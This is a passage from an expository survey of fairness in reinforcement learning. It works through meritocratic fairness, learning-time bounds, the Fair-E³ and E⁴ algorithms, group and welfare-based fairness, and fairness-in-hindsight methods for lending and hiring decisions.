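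The condition is also limited because it compares only the actions available in a single state. For example, a company might have two branches, both with γ = 0.5, only one of which has hired from the new pool before. In that branch, a hire from the new pool earns 0.8 and one from the familiar pool earns 0.6, so applicants from the new pool must get at least an equal chance. The other branch is still in the starting state, where the condition allows it to reject them every time. Two equally able applicants from the new pool can therefore be treated very differently, because the condition doesn't compare applicants across states. Jabbari and colleagues left open whether a guarantee could also hold across time without a large loss of performance.

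### Whose reward counts?

The reward in the hiring example is the firm's productivity. Cimpean, Orzan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness-Aware Reinforcement Learning (FAReL)*, object that a rule based on the company's reward need not be fair from the point of view of the people it affects. Their example is a credit card company that checks transactions for fraud. If one continent has more fraudulent transactions than another, checking more of its transactions may bring the company a higher reward, and the meritocratic rule allows this. Cimpean and colleagues doubt that a higher rate of fraud is enough to justify the extra checks, since honest customers would face more of them because of where they live. Unlike job applicants, who want to be chosen, these customers are only inconvenienced when the company selects their transactions.

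Wen and colleagues avoid the problem by using two kinds of reward. In their lending example, the bank's reward is its expected profit minus a penalty for risk, while an applicant's reward is 1 if he gets a loan and 0 if he doesn't. Their model can also include harm from a refusal, such as when a rejected applicant turns to a more expensive lender and becomes less able to repay later loans. The bank maximises its reward, subject to the condition that applicants from the majority and the minority receive equal rewards on average over time. Unlike the condition of Jabbari and colleagues, this condition can require even a fully informed bank to give up profit. But like statistical parity, it doesn't protect individual applicants.

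The firm's reward also leaves out benefits to third parties. Gajane and colleagues cite Holzer's review of the long-term effects of affirmative action in hiring. It found clear benefits for minorities and low-income communities, and little evidence that affirmative action weakens performance. In medicine, for example, minority physicians are more likely to treat minority and low-income patients. If a hospital's reward counts only its own revenue, Q* would exclude the benefit to those patients, however large γ is.

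### When the reward is biased

The firm's reward may also fail to reflect its own interests accurately. Exact fairness, like the bandit rule, treats the reward as accurate. Gajane and colleagues note that meritocratic fairness has been criticized for failing to correct past inequities, and Cimpean and colleagues warn that an algorithm trained on a company's earlier hiring decisions may worsen the bias in those decisions.

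Looking further ahead can sometimes reduce bias in the rewards. *Group Fairness in Bandit Arm Selection* (Schumann, Lang and colleagues, 2019) contrasts a biased early impression of a new employee with a later review based on measured performance, which may be less biased. It also proposes a correction that treats the observed reward for one group as the true reward plus a bias, which the algorithm estimates from the data. To distinguish the bias from a real difference in quality, the method has to assume that the two groups' true rewards are equal on average. This is much the same as Friedler and colleagues' "we're all equal" assumption, and a firm that rejects it has no reason to accept the correction.

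Bias can sustain itself when the people a firm hires judge later applicants. *On Mitigating Affinity Bias through Bandits with Evolving Biased Feedback* (Faw, Caramanis and Hoffmann, 2025) studies affinity bias, the tendency to prefer people like oneself. In the paper's model, a group's true quality stays the same, but its ratings rise with its share of past hires. In the simplest version, the average rating is the true quality multiplied by that share.

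Suppose group A has a true quality of 0.4 and group B has 0.6, but eight of the ten people on the hiring committee come from A. The committee gives A an average rating of 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 and B one of 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12. If every new employee joins the committee, hiring only from B would produce higher ratings than hiring only from A, but only after more than ten rounds. The discounted total is higher for hiring only from A at γ = 0.9 and for hiring only from B at γ = 0.99. A firm that trusted the biased ratings would therefore choose the better group only if it were very patient.

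Faw and colleagues tested standard bandit algorithms on two groups with these qualities, over 20,000 hires per run. The algorithms usually made more than half their hires from the worse group when the initial bias strongly favoured it, and sometimes even when the bias favoured the better group. Another algorithm does much better. It hires from each group in turn and drops a group only once its ratings have fallen clearly behind. Taking turns keeps the committee balanced, so the ratings come to reflect the true order of the groups. The algorithm's regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of hires, provided there are enough hires. It behaves like a fair learner, so equal treatment during learning can also make a firm's information more accurate.

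### Necessary but not sufficient?

Jabbari and colleagues respond to the charge of conditional discrimination by saying that their condition is necessary for fairness but not sufficient. This strengthens their negative results, because if this condition makes learning slow, any stricter one must too. It also weakens their positive results, because an algorithm that satisfies the condition may still treat people unfairly.

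As with the Lipschitz condition, this reply answers objections that the condition permits too much, because a regulator can add further rules. It is weaker when the rewards are biased, because the condition can then forbid a fair decision. In the committee example at γ = 0.9, hiring from A has the higher Q* if the ratings are the rewards. An exactly fair firm is therefore not allowed to give B the better chance, although B is the better group. The condition would allow this if the rewards were the true qualities, but the firm never observes them. The condition is necessary for fairness only if the reward measures something that people should be judged by.

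Jabbari, the first author, has since worked with Wang on a fairness condition that doesn't depend on the firm's reward. They consider a bank that lends to members of two groups. Each member has a credit score that rises with repayment and falls with default. The bank is fair if the two groups' average scores differ by at most α after its decisions. Meeting this condition can require the bank to invest in the group with the lower average.

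Suppose the bank gains 1 from a repaid loan and loses 4 from a default, while a borrower's score rises by 1 if she repays and falls by 2 if she defaults. On average, lending to an applicant with a 70 per cent chance of repaying costs the bank 0.5 but raises her score by 0.1. Jabbari and Wang call such applicants investment candidates. They prove that meeting the condition in a single round can cost the bank nearly all its profit, even if the groups are almost identical. But they also prove that simple investment policies can keep the cost low over many rounds.

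Under exact fairness, a patient bank may favour this applicant if it expects to profit from her later loans. If she takes her improved score to another bank, lending to her still costs the first bank 0.5 and brings it nothing later. Refusing her then has the higher Q*, so the bank may refuse her every time.

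## How much does long-term fairness slow a learning agent down?

In a bandit problem with k arms, a fair learner has to choose by lottery until the better arm is clear, which raises the number of rounds it needs from about k to about k³. Jabbari and colleagues proved that in an MDP, the delay can grow exponentially with the number of states.

### A chain with an unknown end

The example is a chain of n states with two actions in each. One action moves the agent forward to the next state, and the other sends it back to the first. In the last state, the forward action keeps the agent where it is. The reward is 0.5 per round in every state except the last, where it is either 0.5 or 1. For instance, the state might record how many people in a row a firm has hired from a new pool. Productivity may rise once 20 people from that pool work together, but a single hire from the familiar pool resets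 the count.

If the last state pays 0.5, both actions are equally good in every state, and exact fairness requires the agent to choose them equally often. If it pays 1, going forward is better in every state, and a fair agent may do so every time. The agent can't tell which case it is in until it reaches the last state, and it has to be fair in both, so until then it must choose between the two actions with equal probability in every round.

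With 21 states, the agent needs 20 forward moves in a row. If a run of m forward moves takes W rounds on average, each attempt at a run of m + 1 takes W + 1 rounds on average. Half of those attempts fail on the last move and force the agent to start again, so the longer run takes 2W + 2 rounds on average. A single forward move takes 2 rounds on average, so a run of m moves takes 2^(m+1) − 2 rounds, and a run of 20 takes 2,097,150. At one hire a day, the firm would need more than 5,700 years on average. An agent with no fairness condition could go forward 20 times and find out within a month.

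While it waits, the fair agent receives a reward of 0.5 per round, although it could be receiving 1. If the last state's reward is only 0.5, the agent loses nothing by tossing a coin, but it has no way to determine that.

Jabbari and colleagues describe an environment with k actions, where one action moves the agent forward and all the others send it back to the start. An agent that chooses at random moves forward once every k rounds on average. With 10 actions, it takes about 10²⁰ rounds on average to make 20 forward moves in a row.

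The chain is a worst case, slow because one wrong move undoes all the agent's progress. If the second action moved the agent back by only one state, an agent choosing by coin toss would reach the last of 21 states in 420 rounds on average. The result also assumes that the agent has no other source of information. A firm that could learn the last state's reward from a competitor's records could favour the better action from the first day.

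### How much the relaxations save

For each of their three fairness conditions, Jabbari and colleagues proved a lower bound on the number of rounds an agent may need before it performs close to optimally. The table gives the order of each bound, with examples for k = 2, α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9.

| Condition | Order of rounds needed | With n = 20 | With n = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact fairness | kⁿ | about 1 million | about 1.1 trillion |
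| Approximate-choice fairness | (k / (1 + kα))ⁿ | about 27,000 | about 750 million |
| Approximate-action fairness | roughly k^(1/(1−γ)) | about 1,000 | about 1,000 |

Approximate-choice fairness lets the agent favour the forward action, but the agent still needs a long unbroken run of forward moves. The formula assumes that an agent with α = 0.1 may go forward with probability 0.6, which is too high. The probabilities of the two actions may differ by at most 0.1, so the limit is 0.55. At that limit, the average wait for 20 forward moves in a row is about 346,000 rounds.

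The tolerance helps more when there are many actions, because k / (1 + kα) never exceeds 1/α. With 100 actions and α = 0.1, each additional state multiplies the bound by about 9 instead of 100. The bound still grows exponentially with the number of states.

Under approximate-action fairness, the agent can ignore differences in Q* of up to α, and distant rewards hardly affect Q*. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 adds 0.12 to Q* if it is 20 rounds away and 0.005 if it is 50 rounds away. All the rewards from round H onwards add at most γ^H / (1 − γ), which is below 0.1 once H reaches 44. The agent therefore only has to look about 44 rounds ahead to find out which actions are substantially worse, even if there are thousands of states. Under exact fairness, even a tiny difference in Q* matters, so the agent has to account for an unseen reward however far away it is.

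Jabbari and colleagues prove the third bound with a short version of the same chain, but their argument has a gap. Going forward is never the worse action in that chain, so approximate-action fairness would allow the agent to do it every time. Different rewards close the gap. Let the first state pay 0.12, the last state either 0 or 1, and all the others nothing. With 15 states, γ = 0.9 and α = 0.1, there are two cases:

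- If the last state pays 0, going back is better by more than 0.1 in every state.
- If the last state pays 1, going forward is better by more than 0.1 in every state.

The agent must not favour either action until it has seen the last state, so it has to choose by coin toss for 32,766 rounds on average. With these rewards and γ = 0.9, the argument works for chains of up to 15 states. In a longer chain, the reward at the end is too distant to make going forward from the first state better by more than 0.1. At γ = 0.95, the limit is 31 states, and the average wait rises to about 2.1 billion rounds. Rewards further along the chain matter to a more patient agent, so it must wait longer.

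### Why optimism is unfair

Many fast learning algorithms rely on optimism under uncertainty. R-MAX, for example, treats any action it has not tried often enough as if it led to the highest possible reward, and keeps choosing such actions until it has enough data to correct that assumption. In the chain, it would soon head for the last state.

This breaks exact fairness if the last state's reward is 0.5, because the algorithm has then favoured one of two equally good actions all along the chain. It can also break approximate-action fairness. An optimistic firm may favour applicants from an unfamiliar pool only because it knows little about them, and later discover that hiring from that pool was much worse in the long run. The UCB algorithm has the same problem in bandits. Jabbari and colleagues write that fairness generally requires "uniformity in the face of uncertainty", which means giving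 equal chances to all actions the agent can't yet rank.

They therefore started from E³ ("explicit explore or exploit"), an older algorithm that Michael Kearns, one of the five authors, had developed with Satinder Singh. E³ was the first reinforcement learning algorithm proven to learn in polynomial time. It also has explicit rules for when to explore and when to collect reward, which makes its exploration easier to control.

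### How Fair-E³ works

The fair version, Fair-E³, satisfies approximate-action fairness. It divides the states into known and unknown ones, and at the start all of them are unknown. It then works as follows:

1. In an unknown state, choose the next H actions at random, with equal probabilities, and record the resulting states and rewards. H is the number of rounds after which later rewards hardly matter, 44 in the example above.
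2. Count a state as known once enough of these random trajectories have started from it.
3. In a known state, use the data to build two models of the MDP. Both replace all the unknown states with a single state that the agent can never leave. In the exploitation model, the known states pay their usual rewards and this extra state pays 0. In the exploration model, the known states pay 0 and the extra state pays 1.
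4. In both models, delete every action whose estimated Q* is more than α below that of the best action in the same state.
5. Find the best remaining policy in each model. Simulate the exploration policy to estimate how likely it is to reach an unknown state soon. If the probability is high enough, follow that policy. Otherwise, follow the exploitation policy for a while.

If the agent meets an unknown state while it is following either policy, it stops and returns to step 1.

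The two models differ only in their rewards. In the exploitation model, the agent gets no further reward once it leaves the known states, so the best policy maximizes reward within them. In the exploration model, the agent gets no reward until it leaves the known states, so the best policy leaves as quickly as possible.

"Soon" in step 5 means within 2T* rounds, where T* is the mixing time of the optimal policy. The mixing time is roughly how long it takes for the share of rounds the policy spends in each state to settle down, wherever it started. The agent doesn't have to know T* in advance, because it can run the algorithm with guesses of 1, 2, 3 and so on, which adds only a polynomial factor.

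#### When a state counts as known

The original E³ counts a state as known when it can estimate the state's reward and where each action leads. Fair-E³ also needs a good estimate of Q* for every action, since without one it would risk unfairness whenever it favoured one action over another. It has to estimate Q* from the random trajectories because its model, which doesn't yet cover the unknown states that may lie ahead, isn't enough to calculate it.

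This requirement makes the learning time exponential in H. With k actions, there are k^H possible sequences of H actions, so a random trajectory follows any particular one with probability 1/k^H. For k = 2 and H = 44, that is about one in 18 trillion. The agent therefore needs a huge number of trajectories before it has good evidence about what the best sequence would earn.

#### Why fair exploration is enough

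Without step 4, the exploration policy could be unfair. Suppose a firm has estimated Q* at 7.4 for hiring from a new pool, 7.3 for a familiar pool and 6.9 for a third. If hiring from the third pool is the quickest way to reach situations the firm has never seen, the unrestricted exploration policy would favour it. With α = 0.2, step 4 removes the third pool and leaves the other two.

Jabbari and colleagues prove that the restriction doesn't trap the agent among the known states. The optimal policy uses only the best actions in each state, and step 4 never deletes those actions. If the optimal policy earns much more than any policy that stays among the known states, it must reach unknown states reasonably often, and the exploration policy can do so too. If the optimal policy hardly ever leaves the known states, the exploitation policy can do nearly as well. So at least one of the two policies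 is always useful.

With high probability, the algorithm is fair in every round. Its random trajectories favour no action, and its two policies use only actions that are within α of the best. The algorithm collects enough data to keep the errors in its estimates below α/2, so they don't break this guarantee.

### What the guarantee is worth

According to Jabbari and colleagues, Fair-E³ becomes near-optimal after a number of rounds of order

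n⁵ · T* · k^(1/(1−γ) + 5) / ( min(α⁴, ε⁴) · ε² · (1 − γ)¹² )

ignoring constants and logarithms. Here ε measures accuracy. The agent counts as near-optimal if the states it visits are worth, on average, at most 2ε/(1 − γ) less than those the optimal policy visits, where a state's worth is the Q* of its best action.

With two actions, ten states, γ = 0.9 and α = ε = 0.1, the formula gives about 3 × 10²⁷ times the mixing time. Even with a mixing time of 1 and a billion rounds per second, that many rounds would take about 100 billion years. The agent would then only have to come within 2 of the optimal value, on a scale from 0 to 10. A real firm would see all its applicants during the early stages of learning, when it still chose mostly by lottery.

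Most of this number comes from the polynomial factors. The exponential term contributes a factor of only about 33,000 here, while (1 − γ)¹² in the denominator contributes a factor of a trillion. At γ = 0.99, the exponential term dominates, and the formula gives about 4 × 10⁶⁶.

The formula also underestimates how quickly learning time rises with γ. The number of trajectories needed to make a state known contains k^H, and H is larger than the 1/(1 − γ) used in the formula. This makes little difference at γ = 0.9, where the formula's other factors are large enough to make up for it. But at γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, H is about 687, while 1/(1 − γ) is only 100. The upper and lower bounds therefore don't match as closely as Jabbari and colleagues suggest, although both are exponential in the discounting horizon.

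Jabbari and colleagues say they didn't try to optimise the running time, so a better analysis might greatly reduce it. Their result shows that an agent can satisfy approximate-action fairness in every round without its learning time growing exponentially with the number of states, but it doesn't provide a method that a firm could use.

### Can a fair agent learn in polynomial time?

Without a fairness condition, an agent can learn to act near-optimally in a number of rounds polynomial in every parameter, including 1/(1 − γ). Jabbari and colleagues ended their paper by asking whether some meaningful notion of fairness also allows this. Several later papers achieve polynomial learning, but under a different kind of fairness condition. Jabbari and Wang observe that later work on fair reinforcement learning constrains the average rewards of populations.

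#### Fairness between groups

Exploration is much easier when fairness compares groups instead of actions. If fairness only requires two groups to get similar results, a bank can try an action as often as it likes, provided the action affects both groups about equally. In the chain, the agent could go forward every time for both groups.

In *Group Fairness in Reinforcement Learning*, Satija, Lazaric and colleagues (2023) use this freedom without allowing any unfairness during learning. They divide time into episodes of fixed length and require the expected total rewards of any two groups to differ by no more than a set amount. The bank must start with a policy it knows is fair by some margin, such as lending to everyone. It follows this policy until its estimates are good enough to try others.

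For each pair of groups, the algorithm then compares an optimistic estimate of one group's rewards with a pessimistic estimate of the other's. It uses only policies that keep this exaggerated gap small enough. With high probability, the bank never violates the condition. Its regret after K episodes is of order √K and polynomial in the number of states, the number of actions and the length of an episode. In a simulated lending problem, an algorithm that used its estimates without this safety margin had very low regret but often violated the condition, while the algorithm with the margin almost never did.

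An updated version of *Algorithms for Fairness in Sequential Decision Making* (Wen and colleagues, 2019) also guarantees fairness between groups during learning. Its algorithm explores with one cautious policy for a fixed number of episodes, then switches to a better one. Its regret after N episodes is of order N^(2/3). Ignoring other factors, that is 10,000 after a million episodes, compared with 1,000 for √N.

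Needing a fair starting policy is a real limitation, because a bank that knows nothing can't be sure its first decisions are fair. Satija and colleagues also concede that their method may equalise the groups by making the better-off group worse off. Like statistical parity, the condition doesn't protect individuals.

Deng, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with Stepwise Fairness Constraints*, require equal approval rates for two groups at every step, either among all applicants or among the qualified ones. They allow violations during learning but prove that both the gap between the groups and the lost reward shrink in inverse proportion to the cube root of the number of episodes. Making either ten times smaller therefore takes about a thousand times as many episodes. In simulations based on credit scores of Black and white Americans, their method achieved a smaller gap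 at a given level of reward than adding a penalty for unfairness did.

The proof assumes that every action, taken in any state, has at least some minimum probability of leading directly to any other state. The chain that made exact fairness so slow violates this assumption, because no action leads directly from its first state to its last, so the guarantee doesn't cover processes of that kind. The algorithm must also repeatedly solve an optimisation problem for which no efficient general method is known, so it may need more than polynomial computing time even though the number of episodes is polynomial.

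#### Fairness as welfare

*On Welfare-Centric Fair Reinforcement Learning* (Cousins, Asadi and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to the original question, because it keeps discounted rewards and gives a bound that is polynomial in 1/(1 − γ). Each beneficiary, such as a demographic group, has its own reward. The agent maximises a welfare function, which combines the beneficiaries' discounted totals into one number. A utilitarian function takes their average, an egalitarian one takes the lowest, and others lie in between.

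Under such a function, one often can't tell whether a single action is fair. Suppose one action gives 1 to Ann and nothing to Ben, and another does the reverse. Under egalitarian welfare, the best policy chooses each half the time, so neither action is a mistake. If a third action gives both of them 2/3, the best policy always chooses it. The agent therefore can't explore by letting the beneficiaries take turns. If Ann and Ben each ran an optimistic algorithm such as UCB, both would probably neglect the third action, because it isn't the best one for either of them.

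Their algorithm, E⁴, also builds on E³. In unknown states, it tries whichever action it has tried least. In known states, it either heads for an unknown state or outputs a policy whose welfare is within ε of the best possible. It never needs to estimate Q* before it may favour an action, so it avoids the k^H random trajectories of Fair-E³. The number of exploratory actions is of order

n² · k · ( H / (ε(1 − γ)) )³

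times a logarithm that includes the number of beneficiaries, if rewards run from 0 to 1 and welfare is egalitarian. H is again log(ε(1 − γ)) / log γ. With the same ten states, two actions, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, this gives about 2 × 10¹³, compared with 3 × 10²⁷ for Fair-E³. At γ = 0.99, it gives about 7 × 10¹⁹, compared with 4 × 10⁶⁶. The accuracy standard is also stricter, because E⁴ may lose at most ε in welfare, while Fair-E³ may lose 2ε/(1 − γ) in value.

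E⁴ learns so much faster partly because its exploratory actions don't have to be fair. Cousins and colleagues acknowledge that these actions could harm some groups unfairly and call for monitoring and controlling this harm. Jabbari and colleagues had required fairness during learning for this reason. A guarantee of fairness that begins only after as many as 20 trillion exploratory decisions would not protect the people affected by those decisions.

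The bound grows only with the logarithm of the number of beneficiaries, so each person could in principle be a separate beneficiary. This would protect individuals without requiring the agent to treat like cases alike. An egalitarian agent might give far more to one of two equally qualified applicants if the other already had enough elsewhere in the process.

The slowdown can become exponential again, depending on the welfare function. The proof for E⁴ covers only functions that change gradually with each beneficiary's total. This excludes Nash welfare, which multiplies the totals together and so changes abruptly when one of them is close to zero. *Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives an optimistic algorithm for several welfare functions and proves that, for Nash welfare, regret must grow exponentially with the number of agents.

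This work can use optimism again because a welfare function allows the agent to favour an action whose value is uncertain. *Achieving Fairness in Multi-Agent Markov Decision Processes Using Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses optimism with another family of fairness functions, and its algorithm runs in polynomial time with regret of order √K after K episodes. *Revisiting Social Welfare in Bandits* (2025) also obtains near-optimal regret in bandit problems with a version of UCB, but finds that stricter fairness criteria require more samples.

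#### Very many groups

Kearns and Roth, who co-wrote the original paper, later worked on group fairness with Eaton, Hussing and colleagues. Their 2025 paper, *Intersectional Fairness in Reinforcement Learning with Large State and Constraint Spaces*, aims to maximise the reward of whichever group receives the least. The method covers intersections of groups because a policy can treat men and women well on average, and do the same for each race, yet treat women of one race badly. With 20 yes-or-no attributes, about a million intersections are possible, too many to check one by one.

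Eaton and colleagues set up a game between a learner and a regulator. The regulator looks for the group that the current policy serves worst and increases the weight of that group's rewards. The learner then finds the best policy for the new weights, and the two repeat these steps. If there are few enough states to list and the regulator can efficiently find the worst-served group, the method is efficient however many groups there are.

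The basic method produces a random mixture of policies that is fair on average, but a single policy in the mixture may treat some group badly. Eaton and colleagues describe a change to the constraints that prevents good results under one policy from cancelling out bad results under another. The method also measures a group's total reward, so a very small group may look badly served even if each member does well. The method allows a separate target for each group, which can correct for this.

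Eaton and colleagues suggest standard algorithms such as E³ and R-MAX for the learner. They can use R-MAX, despite its optimism, because their fairness condition applies only to the policies the method finally produces. The condition does not protect applicants who arrive while the learner is still exploring.

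## How can similar people be treated alike when they arrive at different times?

Applicants who arrive while a learner is still exploring may be treated much worse than similar applicants who arrive later. Suppose a firm turns down one woman this year, learns more about what the job requires, and hires an equally able woman next year. The condition of Jabbari and colleagues compares only the actions available at one moment, so it doesn't apply to this pair. Heidari and Krause (2018) note in *Preventing Disparate Treatment in Sequential Decision Making* that the bandit rule of Joseph and colleagues doesn't apply either. Whether the firm wronged the first woman depends on whether a later decision can make an earlier one unfair.

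### Two ways to compare across time

Gupta and Kamble (2018), in *Individual Fairness in Hindsight*, give two possible answers. They consider decisions that everyone affected ranks the same way. For instance, borrowers prefer larger loans, and convicts prefer shorter sentences. Each decision is a number x from 0 to 1, where higher numbers are better for the person. A loan can be expressed as a fraction of the largest one the bank offers. Because loan sizes can vary gradually between applicants, the bank doesn't need a lottery.

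Let x_t be the decision about the person who arrives in round t, and c_t her record. Fairness across time requires, for every pair of rounds t and t′,

|x_t − x_t′| ≤ K · d(c_t, c_t′)

This is the Lipschitz condition, applied to everyone who ever applies. Fairness in hindsight requires only that, for every earlier round t′,

x_t ≥ x_t′ − K · d(c_t, c_t′)

K is a constant that converts distances between people into permitted differences between decisions. Suppose K = 1, an earlier applicant received a decision of 0.6, and a newcomer is at distance 0.1 from him. Fairness across time requires her decision to be between 0.5 and 0.7. Fairness in hindsight requires only that it be at least 0.5, so the bank could give her 1.

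Gupta and Kamble defend the one-sided rule by asking who has a complaint. If two similar people, A and B, apply for loans and B gets a much larger one, A will think this unfair, but B probably won't. If A applied first, the bank had not yet given a larger loan to anyone like her. They therefore consider her treatment fair at the time, even if it looks unfair in retrospect.

When several people have applied before, each one sets a minimum for the newcomer, and the highest of these applies. If another earlier applicant received 0.9 and is 0.3 away from the newcomer, her minimum rises from 0.5 to 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6. Two people with identical records are at distance 0, so the loan for a given record can rise over time but never fall.

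Gupta and Kamble reject counting the date of an application as a difference between people, which would give a bank more freedom. The bank could then treat someone from one group well, later treat a similar person from another group badly, and justify it by the passage of time alone. But fairness in hindsight allows the same inequality when the bad treatment comes first. Their general definitions also let K grow with the number of rounds between two people. If K eventually reaches 50, a distance of 0.01 permits a difference of 0.5, and only people with identical records keep full protection. Their results on learning use a constant K.

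### Why an early mistake lasts forever

Gupta and Kamble prove that if the bank already knows how profitable each kind of applicant is, both rules allow the same long-run average profit as the best fixed Lipschitz rule. Fairness in hindsight can therefore give the bank only a temporary advantage. In one of their examples, a twelfth of the applicants cost the bank 1 per unit lent, and the others earn it 1.2. The two kinds are at distance 1, and K is 0.5. The best fixed rule lends 1 to the good applicants and 0.5 to the bad ones. Under fairness in hindsight, the bank can lend nothing to bad applicants who arrive before any good one, but once it has lent 1 to a good applicant, it must lend at least 0.5 to every later bad one.

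The rules differ greatly when the bank has to learn. Suppose it enters a new market and doesn't know whether young borrowers default more or less often than old ones. Lending an 18-year-old an amount x between 0 and 1 earns x on average if the young are good risks and loses x if they are bad risks, so the best loan is either 1 or 0. The bank has to choose x for the first 18-year-old before it knows which, and under fairness across time it must lend every later 18-year-old the same amount. On each of them it then earns 1 − x less than it could have if the young are good risks, and x less if they are bad risks. One of these shortfalls is at least 0.5, so after 1,000 such applicants the bank's total shortfall, or regret, is at least 500 in the worse case, even if it learned the truth from the first ten.

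Gupta and Kamble prove this more generally. If the bank considers two models of its customers possible, and each model has a single best fair rule that differs from the other's, the worst-case regret of any policy that is fair across time eventually grows in proportion to time. Letting K grow doesn't help, because people with identical records must still get identical loans.

### Cautious Fair Exploration

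Under fairness in hindsight, the bank can correct a loan that was too small but not one that was too large. Gupta and Kamble designed an algorithm around this, called Cautious Fair Exploration (CaFE). The bank starts with a finite list of models, one of which is true. Each model gives the probability of repayment for every kind of applicant and every size of loan. With T rounds in total, the algorithm works as follows:

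1. Give every applicant the same small loan ε.
2. After each outcome, calculate how probable each model makes the outcomes so far. Keep lending ε until one model has, at some point, made them at least T times as probable as each rival did.
3. Treat that model as true from then on. Among the Lipschitz rules that give everyone at least ε, use the one with the highest expected profit.

This is fair in hindsight because everyone gets the same loan during exploration, the rule in step 3 satisfies the Lipschitz condition, and nobody in step 3 gets less than ε.

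The bank loses money while it explores. Afterwards, it must still lend ε to people it would rather refuse, which costs up to about εT over all rounds. It chooses a wrong model with probability of order 1/T, so such errors add only a constant to its expected regret.

A smaller ε makes the permanent minimum cheaper but can make learning slower. If almost everyone repays a tiny loan, tiny loans reveal little about who would repay a large one. Gupta and Kamble let L(ε) stand for the average evidence that one loan of size ε provides for telling apart the two models that are hardest to distinguish. Exploration then takes about log T / L(ε) rounds. If L(ε) shrinks like ε^M as ε gets smaller, the regret is roughly

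log T / ε^M + εT

Setting ε = T^(−1/(M+1)) balances the two terms, apart from the logarithm, and gives regret of order

T^(M/(M+1)) · log T

The exponent therefore depends on how quickly loans become less informative as they get smaller. If M = 0, a tiny loan is as informative as a full one, and the regret is only of order log T. This happens, for example, if people are equally likely to repay loans of any size. If x is instead the probability of making a loan of fixed size, the bank learns only when it lends, so the evidence is proportional to x and M = 1. For a million rounds, ignoring constants, the results are as follows.

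| M | Loan during exploration, as a share of the maximum | Rounds of exploration | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000001 | 14 | 14 |
| 1 | 0.001 | 14,000 | 14,000 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 140,000 | 140,000 |

In the published version of the paper, Gupta and Kamble (2021) describe a case where the bank does much better. If the best rule gives everyone at least, say, 0.2 under every model on the list, the bank can explore at 0.2 without committing itself to giving anyone more than the best rule would. Its regret is then of order log T, if loans of this size reveal which model is true.

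No algorithm that is fair in hindsight can do substantially better than CaFE in the worst case. Gupta and Kamble construct an example in which a single full loan would reveal the truth, so a bank without any fairness rule can keep its total loss to at most 1. Under fairness in hindsight, that full loan would commit the bank to full loans forever. The bank therefore has to start with small loans, and with M = 2 its regret grows almost as fast as T^(2/3), where T^(2/3) is 10,000 after a million rounds. If loans below a certain size reveal nothing, the regret can again grow in proportion to time.

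### Precedent and the people who come first

The bank's caution disadvantages early applicants. With M = 2 in the table, about the first 140,000 people each get 1 per cent of the maximum loan, however reliable they are. The next applicant may have the same record as one of them and get the full amount. If the bank opened its first branches where mostly one group lives, that group will receive most of the small loans, and the other group will benefit from what the bank has learned.

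Gupta and Kamble present fairness in hindsight as a basic safeguard against claims of discrimination, but an employer could satisfy it and still lose a case, because the evidence can come from after the decision. Heidari and Krause explain that, in American law, people usually show disparate treatment by pointing to similar people outside their protected group whom the employer treated better. In one of their examples, an employer rejects a qualified applicant and then keeps looking for people with equal qualifications.

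The main argument for the one-sided rule is an analogy with legal precedent. Under the doctrine of *stare decisis*, courts follow earlier rulings when they decide similar cases, but new rulings seldom change the outcomes of old ones. Gupta and Kamble also compare CaFE's cautious start to the law, which often treats new issues strictly at first and more liberally later, as when a country decriminalises something. They say shoppers look to precedent too, citing research by Bolton and co-workers in which customers judged prices by past prices and thought an increase unfair if it exceeded the rise in the seller's costs.

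Precedent is a good reason not to reopen every old decision, but it gives little support to a rule that only lets decisions become more generous. A court that follows precedent normally has to avoid being either harsher or more lenient than before, which is closer to fairness across time. In many lawsuits, the people affected also disagree about which decisions are better, since a ruling that helps a tenant hurts her landlord.

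Courts can also overrule a precedent they now consider mistaken, but fairness in hindsight has no such exception. If a clerk accidentally gives one applicant a far too generous loan, every later applicant with the same record is entitled to as much. In a recession, the bank can't lend less to a kind of borrower who has become riskier. Gupta and Kamble assume that expected profits stay the same over time, and they suggest further work on profits that change.

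Joseph and colleagues' rule lets a bank treat applicants differently once it has enough data, but fairness in hindsight never lets it take back an earlier concession, however much evidence it has.

### Letting old decisions expire

Heidari and Krause compare only people who arrive within m rounds of each other. They also allow a slack τ greater than 0, so the condition is

|x_t − x_t′| ≤ d(c_t, c_t′) + τ whenever |t − t′| ≤ m

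Unlike fairness in hindsight, this protects an applicant from being treated much worse than similar people who arrive soon after her. The window has to be finite because otherwise the learner might have to repeat an early mistake forever.

The algorithm Consistently Follow the Leader can use almost any learning method. It trains a predictor on the outcomes so far and calculates the range of decisions allowed for the newcomer, given the last m decisions. If the prediction lies in this range, the algorithm uses it. Otherwise, it uses the nearest value in the range. The triangle inequality guarantees that the range is never empty.

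A learner that has found a good predictor can follow it without restriction after at most m/τ further rounds. Suppose m = 50 and τ = 0.1, and all applicants have identical records. The bank gives the first applicant 0 and then discovers that everyone should get 1. It can give the next 50 applicants only 0.1 and the 50 after them 0.2, so it makes 450 partial loans before the first full one. People who apply far apart in time can therefore still get very different loans, but the bank has to change the amount gradually. The result assumes that every predictor the bank might choose already treats similar people similarly.

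Heidari and Krause tested the algorithm by predicting the rate of violent crime in 1,994 American communities. An ordinary learner's successive predictions were so inconsistent that even a window of one round would have required a slack above 0.8, on a scale from 0 to 1. Their algorithm was less accurate with longer windows and lost accuracy faster as the slack shrank, but its errors remained comparable to the ordinary learner's. They found similar results on census records of income.

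Someone has to choose how long the window is, and Gupta and Kamble count it as an advantage of their rule that it doesn't need one. A bank that wants to change its policy quickly would prefer a short window, while a rejected applicant would want a long one.

### Prices, salaries and no way back

In *Algorithmic Challenges in Ensuring Fairness at the Time of Decision*, Salem, Gupta and Kamble (2021) extend fairness in hindsight to other ways of comparing people. They take any comparative rule for one-off decisions and require each new decision to satisfy it relative to all earlier decisions. For example, if students must pay at most 90 per cent of the adult price, a cinema can charge a student no more than 90 per cent of the lowest adult price it has ever charged.

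Another of their examples is a firm that must pay women and men the same on average. Women's average pay in 2022 must be at least as high as men's in 2020. Average pay can rise from year to year but can't fall, and it must be equal for women and men within each year.

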